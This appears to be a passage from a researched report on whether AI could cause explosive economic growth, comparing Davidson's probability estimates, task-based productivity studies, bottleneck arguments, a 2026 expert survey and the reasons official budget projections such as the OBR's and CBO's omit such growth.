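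The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. According to the model, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The largest commitment they mention is $500 billion. Such large investments pay off in the model because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn each year. With the first two pessimistic assumptions, the recommended investment falls only to about 15 percent of world output.

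Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it, because GATE does not separately model robotics or the time firms need to adopt new technology, and both would make a large investment less attractive. The growth rates at 30 or 40 percent automation come from simulations that include this investment boom, so they are much less reliable than the general finding that growth could speed up well before full automation.

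### How likely Davidson and the others think it is

Davidson's headline estimate for explosive growth by 2100, more than 10 percent, combines a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than a third that it causes explosive growth. His working estimate, in an appendix, is about 30 percent. There he uses a stricter definition, with income per person growing by more than 30 percent a year for over ten years. The estimate has three main steps:

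| Step | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a top human worker could do remotely | about 45% |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | about 80% |
| No unexpected bottleneck prevents it | about 75% |
| All three | about 27% |

A small chance of explosive growth without such AI brings the total to about 28 percent, which he rounds up.

For the first step, Davidson gives 70 percent of the weight to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when developers will be able to afford enough computing power. The rest goes to a survey of AI researchers and to his own study of how long comparable technologies took to develop. The 80 percent reflects his confidence in theories in which new ideas drive growth, adjusted for other models that also produce explosive growth and for the chance that every model fails in such an unfamiliar economy. He did very little research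 on the bottlenecks.

Davidson considers a slowdown more likely than explosive growth. He gives a probability of about 40 percent to income per person growing by an average of less than 1.5 percent a year, which means incomes would take at least 47 years to double. He gives about 25 percent to growth continuing at 1.5 to 5 percent, and about 8 percent to growth staying above 5 percent for more than 20 years without ever becoming explosive. If advanced AI doesn't arrive, he puts the probability of a slowdown at about 65 percent, mainly because of slower population growth.

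He calls these numbers tentative and says that on another day he might put the probability of explosive growth as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. The estimate depends most on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who shared his other views but was 90 percent sure of such AI by 2080 would put the probability at about 55 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar conclusion. If AGI arrives this century, they rate explosive growth "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 percent on their scale) and consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. They describe Davidson's 30 percent estimate as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes the chance that such AI never arrives. His conditional estimate is about 60 percent, at the upper end of their range.

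Their estimate follows a review of nine objections, each with a probability that it would prevent explosive growth:

| Chance of preventing explosive growth | Objections |
|---|---|
| 10 to 33% | Regulation; inputs such as land that can't grow quickly; slow automation; AI too unreliable or hard to control; official statistics that miss the growth |
| 1 to 10% | Research harder than expected; a preference for human-made goods and services; earlier technologies that didn't speed up growth; physical limits |

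If each of the first five objections had a 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5 percent chance, and all nine were independent, the probability that none of them prevented it would be only about 27 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections aren't independent. If AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, for instance, it will help overcome several obstacles at once, which makes it more likely that all nine objections fail together. The argument is sound, but they don't calculate how much this raises the probability, and their final estimate depends heavily on it.

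Davidson published his figures in 2021, before the recent advances in AI. Coefficient Giving, the funder he wrote for (then called Open Philanthropy), now warns that some of the content may be outdated. In 2025 he worked mainly on whether AI could speed up its own development through better software and chips. Potlogea and Ho argued that year that anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably overconfident. Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities in their September 2025 revision, but they think a period of rapid growth is likely at some point, even if current economic data show no sign of it.

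## Why most economists expect a smaller effect from AI

Models of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly all work. Most economists who estimate AI's effect on growth instead consider how much AI tools will save on the tasks they can help with. Their estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Many of them also doubt that far better AI would make growth explosive, because they expect that the tasks still left to people would hold back production.

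### Adding up the savings task by task

Suppose a firm spends 10 percent of its budget on bookkeeping, and new software halves the cost of that work. The firm's total costs fall by 5 percent, so it can produce about 5 percent more with the same money. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this reasoning to the whole American economy, using a result known as Hulten's theorem:

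gain in TFP = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Acemoglu assumes that about 20 percent of GDP is exposed to AI and that firms will find it worth automating 23 percent of that within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of GDP. In experiments, AI tools saved roughly a quarter of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

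Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses Acemoglu's formula for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and gets about twice Acemoglu's estimate by 2035. The main reason is a different reading of one dataset. Researchers had sorted work tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do, and numbered the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI can do half of a task, and left those tasks out. According to Arnon, it means AI can do 50 to 90 percent of the task. Including these tasks raises the share of GDP exposed to AI from 20 to 40 percent. With that change, Acemoglu's calculation would give 1.4 percent, close to Arnon's 1.5 percent.

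Arnon also projects further ahead. The affected share of GDP grows from just under 10 to about 15 percent over two decades, and the saving on labour costs rises from 25 to 40 percent. TFP is 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of profitable new uses. A boost of less than 0.04 points a year remains because AI shifts the economy towards sectors whose productivity was already growing faster.

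Economists at the OECD are more optimistic. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) multiply exposure and savings by the share of firms that will use AI in their core business. They expect that share to reach 30 to about 60 percent in the United States by 2034, depending on whether AI spreads as slowly as electricity or as fast as mobile phones. They also assume AI saves 30 percent of all inputs to a task, including equipment and office space. If 40 percent of the economy is exposed, 60 percent of firms adopt AI and each saves 30 percent, TFP rises by about 7 percent in a decade. That is roughly the top of the range in their review of the evidence, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025).

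The best-known high estimate came from Goldman Sachs in 2023. The bank's economists expected AI to automate about a quarter of current work and to spread widely within ten years.

| Estimate for the United States | Extra growth per year over about a decade | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | TFP |
| Arnon | 0.2 points at the peak | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues, review | 0.3 to 0.7 points | TFP |
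| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 study | 0.4 to 1.3 points | Labour productivity |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | about 1.5 points | Labour productivity |

The last two rows would be somewhat lower if they measured TFP, but the highest estimate would still be many times the lowest. Small differences in exposure, adoption and savings compound when multiplied together, and nobody has good data on any of the three.

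### Why this method can't produce an explosion

All of these estimates use a fixed list of tasks that AI can do. Arnon lets AI become cheaper and spread further, but still takes the list from ratings of language models as they were in 2023. Once firms have automated every task on the list that is worth automating, growth returns to its old rate. Even if AI made every task in Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of GDP free, the formula would give a gain of only 4.6 percent.

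Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. If total costs fall by a fraction c, the same budget buys 1 / (1 − c) times as much output. The approximation makes almost no difference for a saving of 0.7 percent, but a saving of 50 percent doubles output, while Hulten's formula gives a gain of only 50 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year raises output about 14-fold in a decade, which would require costs across the whole economy to fall by about 93 percent. No estimate based on current tools is close to a saving that large.

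The calculation also leaves out the automation and research feedbacks that drive explosive growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these are the most important channels and that even a modest shift towards computer-intensive research could double productivity growth. Arnon says his projection omits new products, changes in quality and the effect on innovation.

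The objection is fair if someone uses the 0.7 percent as a forecast of everything AI might do, but weaker if they use it to estimate what firms will save in ten years with tools much like those the ratings cover. However, the tools have already changed a good deal since 2023, and the formula does not predict how fast the list of tasks will grow.

### Bottlenecks

A stronger reason for doubt applies even to very capable AI. Let X be the output of the tasks that machines do and Z the output of the tasks that people do, and suppose total output is

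Y = 2XZ / (X + Z)

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, machine output (X) is a poor substitute for human output (Z). If both start at 1, total output (Y) is also 1. Raising X to 10 while Z stays at 1 raises Y to about 1.8, and even an infinite X would raise it only to 2.

Growth fades quickly in such an economy. If X grows by 30 percent a year while Z stays at 1, total output grows by 13 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the tenth and 0.2 percent in the nineteenth. The automated half's share of income also shrinks as it improves, because its output becomes cheaper. When X is ten times Z, only one-eleventh of all income goes to machines. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that spending shifts towards services such as teaching and nursing because their productivity grows slowly.

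Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford University, calls the slow tasks weak links. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, yet are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so by his reasoning an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

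Proponents of explosive growth reply that Z is fixed only while people have to do those tasks. If machines can do them too, investment increases X and Z together, and Y grows as fast as they do. This follows directly from the formula, and Jones doesn't dispute it. His working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

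The length of the delay depends on what happens to people after machines take over their work. The table keeps the elasticity at 0.5 and assumes machines can supply unlimited amounts of every automated task.

| Share of tasks automated | Rise in output if people keep their old tasks | Rise in output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
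| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The real outcome would fall somewhere between the last two columns, since an accountant can't become a surgeon in a year. But the ceiling rises so steeply that a few hard-to-automate tasks wouldn't rule out a long period of very fast growth. Bottlenecks would keep growth ordinary only if people kept a large share of the tasks or automation reached the later ones slowly.

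### What the historical evidence can show

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) measure how automation has worked so far. In their US data, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

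These numbers are provisional. The abstract of a February draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more on a slightly different measure. The March version says its figures may change again.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which both production and research have weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in the simulation is 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100. The 2040 gain amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is within the range of the task-based estimates.

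The same model can also produce very fast growth. In its fastest scenario, which assumes progress like Moore's Law (the rapid, regular improvement of computer chips) everywhere, annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The model doesn't establish that growth will be slow, since it gives 4 percent more output under one set of assumptions and 13 percent annual growth under another. Its results depend heavily on how fast machines improve and take over new tasks, and past data on that pace come from machines that could do far less.

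Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also raised the problem of bottlenecks when he reviewed Davidson's report. He was concerned that rapid progress in some activities does little for the economy while others lag. Davidson again answers that AI able to do everything a worker can do would leave no human activity to lag. But he partly concedes the point, because his own estimate allows for an unexpected bottleneck.

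In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus looked for signs that explosive economic growth was approaching. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would spend a growing share of their money on computers as prices fell, and more income would go to the owners of capital. Productivity and investment should also grow faster. Nordhaus ran seven tests, mostly on American data, and five gave evidence against approaching explosive growth. Capital's share of income and the role of information technology within capital were rising, but so slowly that he put any explosion about a century away or more.

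Nordhaus's tests are useful because they turn a vague prediction into measurable quantities. Their weakness is that they estimate how well computers replaced other inputs in the past. A computer that can do payroll but can't answer the phone is a poor substitute for an office worker, but one that can do both might replace the worker completely. The elasticity of substitution could therefore change within a few years, without any sign of the change in older data. Although a positive result on the tests would be good evidence that an explosion was coming, a negative result mostly shows that it hadn't started.

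### Slow adoption, energy, regulation and measurement

Full automation would remove the need for human labour, but some of the other obstacles that economists mention don't come from labour at all.

Many economists expect businesses to adopt AI about as slowly as factories reorganised around electric motors, which took decades. Arnon finds that new technologies typically reach 40 to 50 percent of workers within a decade of their launch. Generative AI is spreading slightly faster, and 26 percent of American workers were using it on the job by late 2024. But occasionally using a chatbot to write an email changes a business far less than reorganising it around AI.

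An AI that could do a whole job might need less reorganisation than a tool that helps with parts of one, and new firms could be set up around it from the start. But adoption would still take time, and even a 100-fold rise in output isn't explosive growth if it is spread over 40 years. Slow adoption alone could therefore reduce explosive growth to a very strong boom.

**Energy and materials.** Data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build. An economy that grew 30 percent a year and used the same energy per unit of output would need to double its energy supply every 2.6 years. Machines that did construction and mining could speed up the building, but they couldn't remove the need for energy.

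Sunlight delivers several thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, so the physical ceiling is far away. If output could grow 5,000-fold before reaching it, 30 percent annual growth could continue for about 32 years. Energy therefore seems more likely to limit how long explosive growth lasts than to rule it out, while construction times could well limit how quickly growth accelerates.

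**Regulation.** A law that reserved certain jobs for people would keep Z in the formula even if machines could do the work. Customers who insisted on human teachers or musicians would have the same effect. But if such rules covered 5 percent of all tasks and everyone moved into that work, output could still rise 20-fold, even if machine output couldn't replace human output at all. That is enough for over 11 years of growth at 30 percent a year. To prevent explosive growth, rules would have to cover much more of the economy or slow all of it, for instance by limiting construction, energy use or AI development. Governments might well adopt such limits if they thought the risks were high enough. Proponents reply that the gains would tempt some country to refuse, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

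**Measurement.** Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so a product whose output rises a millionfold while its price collapses may add little to GDP. They are also slow to include new products. Official growth could therefore stay modest even if AI changed daily life a great deal. The weights matter much less under full automation, because if the output of everything grows by 30 percent, GDP does too, whatever the weights. GDP is therefore likely to understate a partial AI boom, but less likely to miss a general explosion.

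### The 2026 survey of experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what four groups expect for the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

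Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls. But only about 3 percent of invited experts completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers to correct for this.

The survey described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030:

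- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

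An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents forecast growth under each scenario and gave an overall forecast that accounted for all of them.

| Group | Average chance of rapid progress | Overall growth forecast, 2025–29 | Overall growth forecast, 2045–49 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
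| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are median forecasts of annual US GDP growth. Summaries of the survey report different numbers for the rapid scenario in 2045–49 because they describe different groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, written for general readers, gives the economists' median of 3.5 percent. The abstract by Karger and colleagues gives "around 4%", the median for economists and AI experts combined. The 5.3 percent figure is the median for AI experts alone.

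The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official and private ones. For 2025–29, eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues use for comparison are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For 2045–49, the two available official projections are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. So the typical economist in the survey expects AI to matter, or is at least more optimistic than the budget forecasters.

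Economists see a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress but still expect only 2.5 percent growth, because they think growth would differ little between scenarios. Their median forecasts for 2045–49 are 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.8 percent with moderate progress and 3.5 percent with rapid progress. Weighted by the chances they give each scenario, these forecasts average about 2.6 percent.

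In written comments, the economists mentioned slow adoption most often as the reason for modest growth. They also cited ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

Economists also expect people to leave the workforce. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. In that case, output per hour would grow by 4 percent a year, half a percentage point faster than GDP. In the models of full automation, by contrast, falling participation barely affects output because machines more than make up for any workers who leave.

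### How wide the range is

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. For 2045–49 with rapid AI progress, the typical economist gives an 80 percent chance that growth will fall between 1 and 7 percent. The typical AI expert's range is 2.3 to 9.3 percent. A quarter of the AI experts have a central forecast of 10 percent or more, and a quarter see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of about 16 percent or higher.

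No group's median forecast comes close to 30 percent growth. The survey can't show how likely respondents think such growth is, because Karger and colleagues didn't ask about chances smaller than one in ten. They also capped growth at 10 percent in their pooled distributions so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate, and they note that some experts gave forecasts well above the cap.

About 80 percent of the total variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–49 comes from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounts for 19 percent, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3 percent. Two economists with different growth forecasts are therefore much more likely to disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite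 from his own comparison of published forecasts in 2025.

Both could be right about the people they studied. In the survey's rapid scenario AI can do most tasks, while models of explosive growth usually need machines that can do all or nearly all of them. Someone who expects explosive growth may therefore be picturing AI well beyond anything in the survey. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about progress, and that two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different things. They also suspect that respondents stuck too closely to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Their result is good evidence about why these economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why most of them disagree with Davidson.

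In February 2026, a second panel of 54 economists, run by the same institute, answered a shorter version of the survey. Their median estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Part of the difference may come from who took part, but opinions may also have shifted as AI improved. The growth forecasts assuming rapid progress were similar in the two surveys. For 2025–29, the second panel forecast 3.0 percent, compared with 3.3 percent in the main survey, and for 2045–49 it forecast 4.0 percent, compared with 3.5 percent. This fits the finding that economists' growth forecasts can stay much the same even when their views on AI change.

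### Is growth accelerating yet?

National statistics don't show a large effect from AI so far. Over the five years to 2025, American GDP grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year and TFP by about 1 percent, both close to their usual rates. Labour productivity grew faster in the year to early 2026, but the San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP series doesn't confirm the speed-up.

Evidence from the job market is mixed. Karger and colleagues describe an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline but couldn't link it to firms that had adopted AI. A February 2026 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged but wages had not fallen. Even a clear loss of jobs would be weak evidence about growth,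 since firms can replace workers with AI that is only slightly cheaper.

Investment has risen much more visibly. Five large American technology companies spent $448 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, about 1.5 percent of American GDP. Even so, this was less than 2 percent of the optimal investment for that year in the GATE model.

Faster AI research would probably show up first inside AI companies. Most public evidence about it comes from those companies, which choose what to measure and have reasons to report rapid progress. GDP may be one of the last places where an acceleration becomes visible. If AI doubled the output of every programmer in the country, GDP would rise by only about 1 percent, because software is such a small part of the economy. AI research could therefore progress rapidly for some years while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

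Labour's share of income might give an earlier sign. It was about 55.5 percent in 2025, and the economists in the survey expect it to fall to 54.3 percent by 2030, or to 52 percent if AI progress is rapid. A much steeper fall, together with faster growth in investment and productivity, would be the pattern Nordhaus looked for and mostly didn't find.

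## Why official projections leave explosive growth out

Most economists expect AI to add modestly to growth, and official forecasters may leave explosive growth out simply because they agree. But forecasters have given other reasons, and outsiders can infer more from how the projections work. A reason that justifies leaving explosive growth out of a baseline may not justify leaving it out of the alternative scenarios, which exist to show what happens if the baseline is wrong.

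### Official publications that do mention it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, lists nine estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Eight are one-off gains of between 1 and 45 percent, most over about a decade. The ninth comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. The council explains that if AI could do every human task, capital would replace labour and the economy would grow by 45 percent a year.

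In the table itself, only a note at the bottom identifies this last figure as a growth rate. A total gain of 45 percent over ten years is about 3.8 percent a year, while growth of 45 percent a year for ten years would make the economy 41 times as large. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's economic report that reuses much of the text, replaces the table entry with "See note" but keeps the 45 percent in the main text.

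The council cites the number but excludes AI of this kind from its analysis, which covers "narrow" or "specialized" AI and concentrates on what economists can measure today. Yet it also names five companies that are trying to build more general AI, and it expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. The US government has therefore acknowledged the possibility of explosive growth in print, but has not projected how output, wages or debt would change.

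In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, did include explosive growth in their scenarios. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots American GDP per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four lines. The first continues the historical trend of 1.9 percent a year, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade. In the third, machines learn to produce everything and income shoots upwards. In the fourth, machines turn against people and humanity dies out.

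The article calls the two extreme lines hypothetical and says there is little evidence for giving either much weight. It favors the line with an extra 0.3 percentage points, which adds only a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. That number is the bottom of a Goldman Sachs range that reaches 3 points, with a median of 1.5, and the article doesn't explain why the bottom is the most reasonable choice. The article gives the authors' own views, not those of the bank that published it, so it isn't an official projection either.

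### Seven possible reasons

| Possible reason | Stated or inferred? | Justifies leaving it out of the baseline? | Out of the alternative scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate to project current law or policy | Stated by CBO and the OBR, but as a rule about policy | No | No |
| The need for comparable results | Stated by CBO for comparing proposals, inferred for comparing years | Partly | No |
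| Reliance on observed history | Stated by the OBR | Yes, as long as people do most of the work | No |
| Technology growth set from outside the model | Inferred | No | No |
| A low judged probability | Stated by two Dallas Fed researchers, inferred for budget offices | Yes, if the judgement is right | No |
| The danger of excusing deficits | Stated by an OBR committee member, but as a point about fiscal policy | Partly | No |
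| A transformed economy makes the question pointless | Partly stated by the Council of Economic Advisers | Yes | Only for the later years |

### Mandates and comparability

The OBR's main legal duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. It assumes unchanged policy to find out whether current policy is sustainable, and CBO assumes current law for similar reasons. These rules concern government policy and don't specify how fast technology will improve. Both agencies already allow for some effect from AI.

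A better version of the argument is that unchanged policy would stop making sense soon after growth took off, and that the OBR isn't allowed to invent new policies. For example, the OBR calculates that if tax thresholds rose only with prices, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would reach the 40 percent tax rate in the late 2060s. If pay grew by 30 percent a year after inflation, that worker would reach it in about three years.

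But the OBR already has a way to deal with this problem. Its chief of staff, Laura Gardiner, told peers that price-linked thresholds would be "quite a weird way to interpret unchanged policy" over 50 years, according to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026). The OBR's baseline therefore raises thresholds with earnings, and a separate scenario shows the effect of raising them with prices. It could make a similar choice for a period of very fast growth. In 2022, Parliament also gave the OBR more freedom to decide what its annual report on fiscal risks contains, so the mandate is a weak explanation for what it leaves out.

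Comparability is a more serious concern for a baseline. The Congressional Budget Office uses its own economic forecast to estimate the effects of the president's budget, so that Congress can compare the proposals with current law on consistent assumptions. If the projected growth rate jumped with every new AI model, lawmakers couldn't tell whether a tax bill had become cheaper or the forecasters had become more optimistic.

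That argument is about comparing proposals. The case for keeping results comparable from year to year seems weaker, because forecasters often change them substantially. In its 2026 report, the OBR cut its projection of the British population in 2074 by about 10 million, added a projection of the capital stock and updated almost all its estimates of tax and spending by age, explaining the changes in an annex. Adding an explosive scenario would disrupt comparisons much less, because the baseline would stay the same.

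### History and models

The OBR lists AI, climate change, trade, ageing and future shocks as sources of uncertainty, then explains its choice of productivity scenarios: "Given this uncertainty, we condition our scenarios for future TFP growth on historical eras." Readers can compare such scenarios with past growth, and it is harder to accuse the OBR of making up a convenient number.

Uncertainty normally calls for a wider range of scenarios, but relying on history limits the range to what has already happened. The OBR's range doesn't even cover all of British history, since output per hour in its higher-productivity scenario grows only about half as fast as it did between 1946 and 1973. So relying on history can explain why there is no explosive scenario, but not why the upside is so small.

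Elsewhere in the same report, the OBR accepts a future without a recent precedent. It uses a population projection in which deaths exceed births in every one of the next 50 years, although since the mid-1970s that has happened only in 2020. Demographers can project this with some confidence because most of the people who will be old in those years are already alive. Nobody can be as confident that machines will become able to do most human work. That is a good reason to put ageing in the baseline and treat explosive growth as a scenario, but it doesn't justify leaving explosive growth out altogether.

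In the models, technology improves at a rate that the forecasters choose. The OBR's table of assumptions, for example, gives the method behind its productivity growth rate as "OBR assumption". Such a model can't produce explosive growth by itself, which might also help explain why the projections leave it out. This explanation is an inference from how the models work, and forecasters could still enter a higher rate.

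But the results would make little sense. With TFP growing by 20 percent a year, the OBR's model would still show people working about 32 hours a week, with unemployment just above 4 percent. A useful scenario would have to include machines that can replace workers, along with assumptions about wages, profits and interest rates. Building it would take a small agency a lot of time. Forecasters do extend their models, though, when they think a question is important enough. In 2026, the OBR estimated for the first time how rising debt might push up interest rates. To do this, it used a second model, in which households of different ages decide how much to work and save.

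### A low probability

Forecasters may leave explosive growth out because they think it is very unlikely. Wynne and Derr come close to giving this reason when they point to the lack of evidence for their extreme paths. The OBR's evidence to the House of Lords on 21 July 2026 makes this explanation harder to accept for the budget offices.

David Miles, one of the OBR's two committee members, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the central scenario allows for a meaningful but not transformational effect from AI. He called it "ludicrously pessimistic" compared with what the optimists expect, and added that even the OBR's upside scenario might be too pessimistic. He said there might be "a quite high chance" that living standards will rise so much over 20 years that the fiscal tightening won't be necessary.

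Miles was discussing growth far below 30 percent. He estimated that productivity growth of about 2.2 percent a year would keep the debt ratio stable, provided governments didn't spend all the extra revenue. The most optimistic AI estimate in the OBR's report, an extra 0.8 points a year, would be enough to reach that rate. His remarks are therefore weak evidence of how likely he thinks explosive growth is, but they suggest that the OBR's choice of growth rate wasn't based on confidence that AI would have only a small effect.

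The reason Miles gave was disagreement among experts. Of two Nobel laureates in economics, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a negligible effect on productivity, while Philippe Aghion expects it to be transformative. With opinions this far apart, Miles said, a forecaster can only publish a central projection and "a significant upside". That is a fair defence of a central projection somewhere in the middle, but it would be more convincing if the upside covered the optimists' forecasts. The upside adds only about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

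The OBR also doesn't choose its baseline on likelihood alone. Tom Josephs, the other committee member, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that 50 years of smooth growth is clearly very unlikely. He considers a path with a major shock roughly every ten years "a more plausible central scenario than the one that we call the baseline". The OBR estimates that such shocks would add about 50 percent of GDP to debt by 2075-76. The baseline growth rate may still be the OBR's central judgement about productivity, but the OBR knows that the smooth path as a whole is an unrealistic simplification.

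A low probability is a sound reason to leave explosive growth out of a baseline, and even Davidson's 30 percent estimate is low enough. The same reasoning doesn't apply to alternative scenarios, since forecasters regularly use them for cases they don't expect.

### The danger of excusing deficits

Optimistic growth assumptions make it easier to postpone unpopular decisions. Miles asked the Lords Economic Affairs Committee whether anyone would want to "roll the dice for a future generation" by counting on AI to solve the problem. The OBR estimates that keeping debt at 95 percent of GDP would require the government to improve its annual budget balance, before interest, by 3.8 percent of GDP from 2031-32 onwards. Waiting until the early 2050s would raise the required improvement to 8 percent, so a government that waited for a boom that never came would leave its successors with about twice the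 adjustment.

One could object that if the boom did come, people today would have made sacrifices for descendants far richer than themselves. Miles accepts that this is almost a moral question. His argument is about how much risk a government should take, not about which growth paths a forecaster should publish. The same worry may also influence the OBR's choice of growth rates, but that is an inference.

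The dispute over American growth shows why the worry is reasonable. The White House's economic assumptions for the 2027 budget (2026) put GDP growth at 3.5 percent in 2026, 3.1 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 and about 2.9 percent a year after that. This averages 3.0 percent, compared with CBO's 1.8 percent.

The White House attributes part of the gap to different policy assumptions. It assumes that its own policies will take effect, including deregulation and cheaper, more plentiful energy, while CBO assumes current law. But the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey don't have to assume current law, and in October 2025 they expected growth of only 1.8 to 2.0 percent a year. CBO's current-law assumption can therefore explain much of the gap only if these forecasters thought most of the policies wouldn't happen or wouldn't work.

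The higher growth rate makes the budget look much healthier. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CRFB Statement on President's FY 2027 Budget* estimates that debt would fall to about 94 percent of GDP by 2036 under the administration's assumptions, while CBO's baseline has it rising to 120 percent. The committee, which campaigns for smaller deficits, says the main reason is the assumed 3 percent growth. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the administration's assumptions. The committee's *An Overview of the President's FY 2027 Budget* repeats the calculation with CBO's growth rate and without the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, and debt reaches 124 percent of GDP, close to the 125 percent it projects without the president's proposals.

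Some of the criticism probably overstates the effect of growth assumptions. The American Action Forum's *CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2027 Budget* finds $7.8 trillion less revenue under CBO's assumptions and attributes this to the difference in growth. But in the White House's sensitivity table, growth that is one point lower in every year from 2026 to 2036 reduces revenue by about $4.4 trillion. At that rate, a gap of 1.2 points would reduce it by a little over $5 trillion.

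The Peterson Foundation's *Three Reasons Why Assuming 3 Percent Growth Is a Budget Gimmick* argues that a decade of 3 percent growth would be unprecedented. That can't be right for American history as a whole, because according to CBO, potential GDP grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1991 to 2001, although the labour force was growing much faster then. Its stronger point is that no current nonpartisan forecast comes close to 3 percent for the next decade.

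AI could conceivably bring growth near 3 percent. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, cites research in which AI raises annual productivity growth by 0.9 points, which would be about enough. Its author thinks AI is a significant part of the administration's calculation, but this is a guess, because the White House attributes the difference between its forecast and others to deregulation, energy and reindustrialisation.

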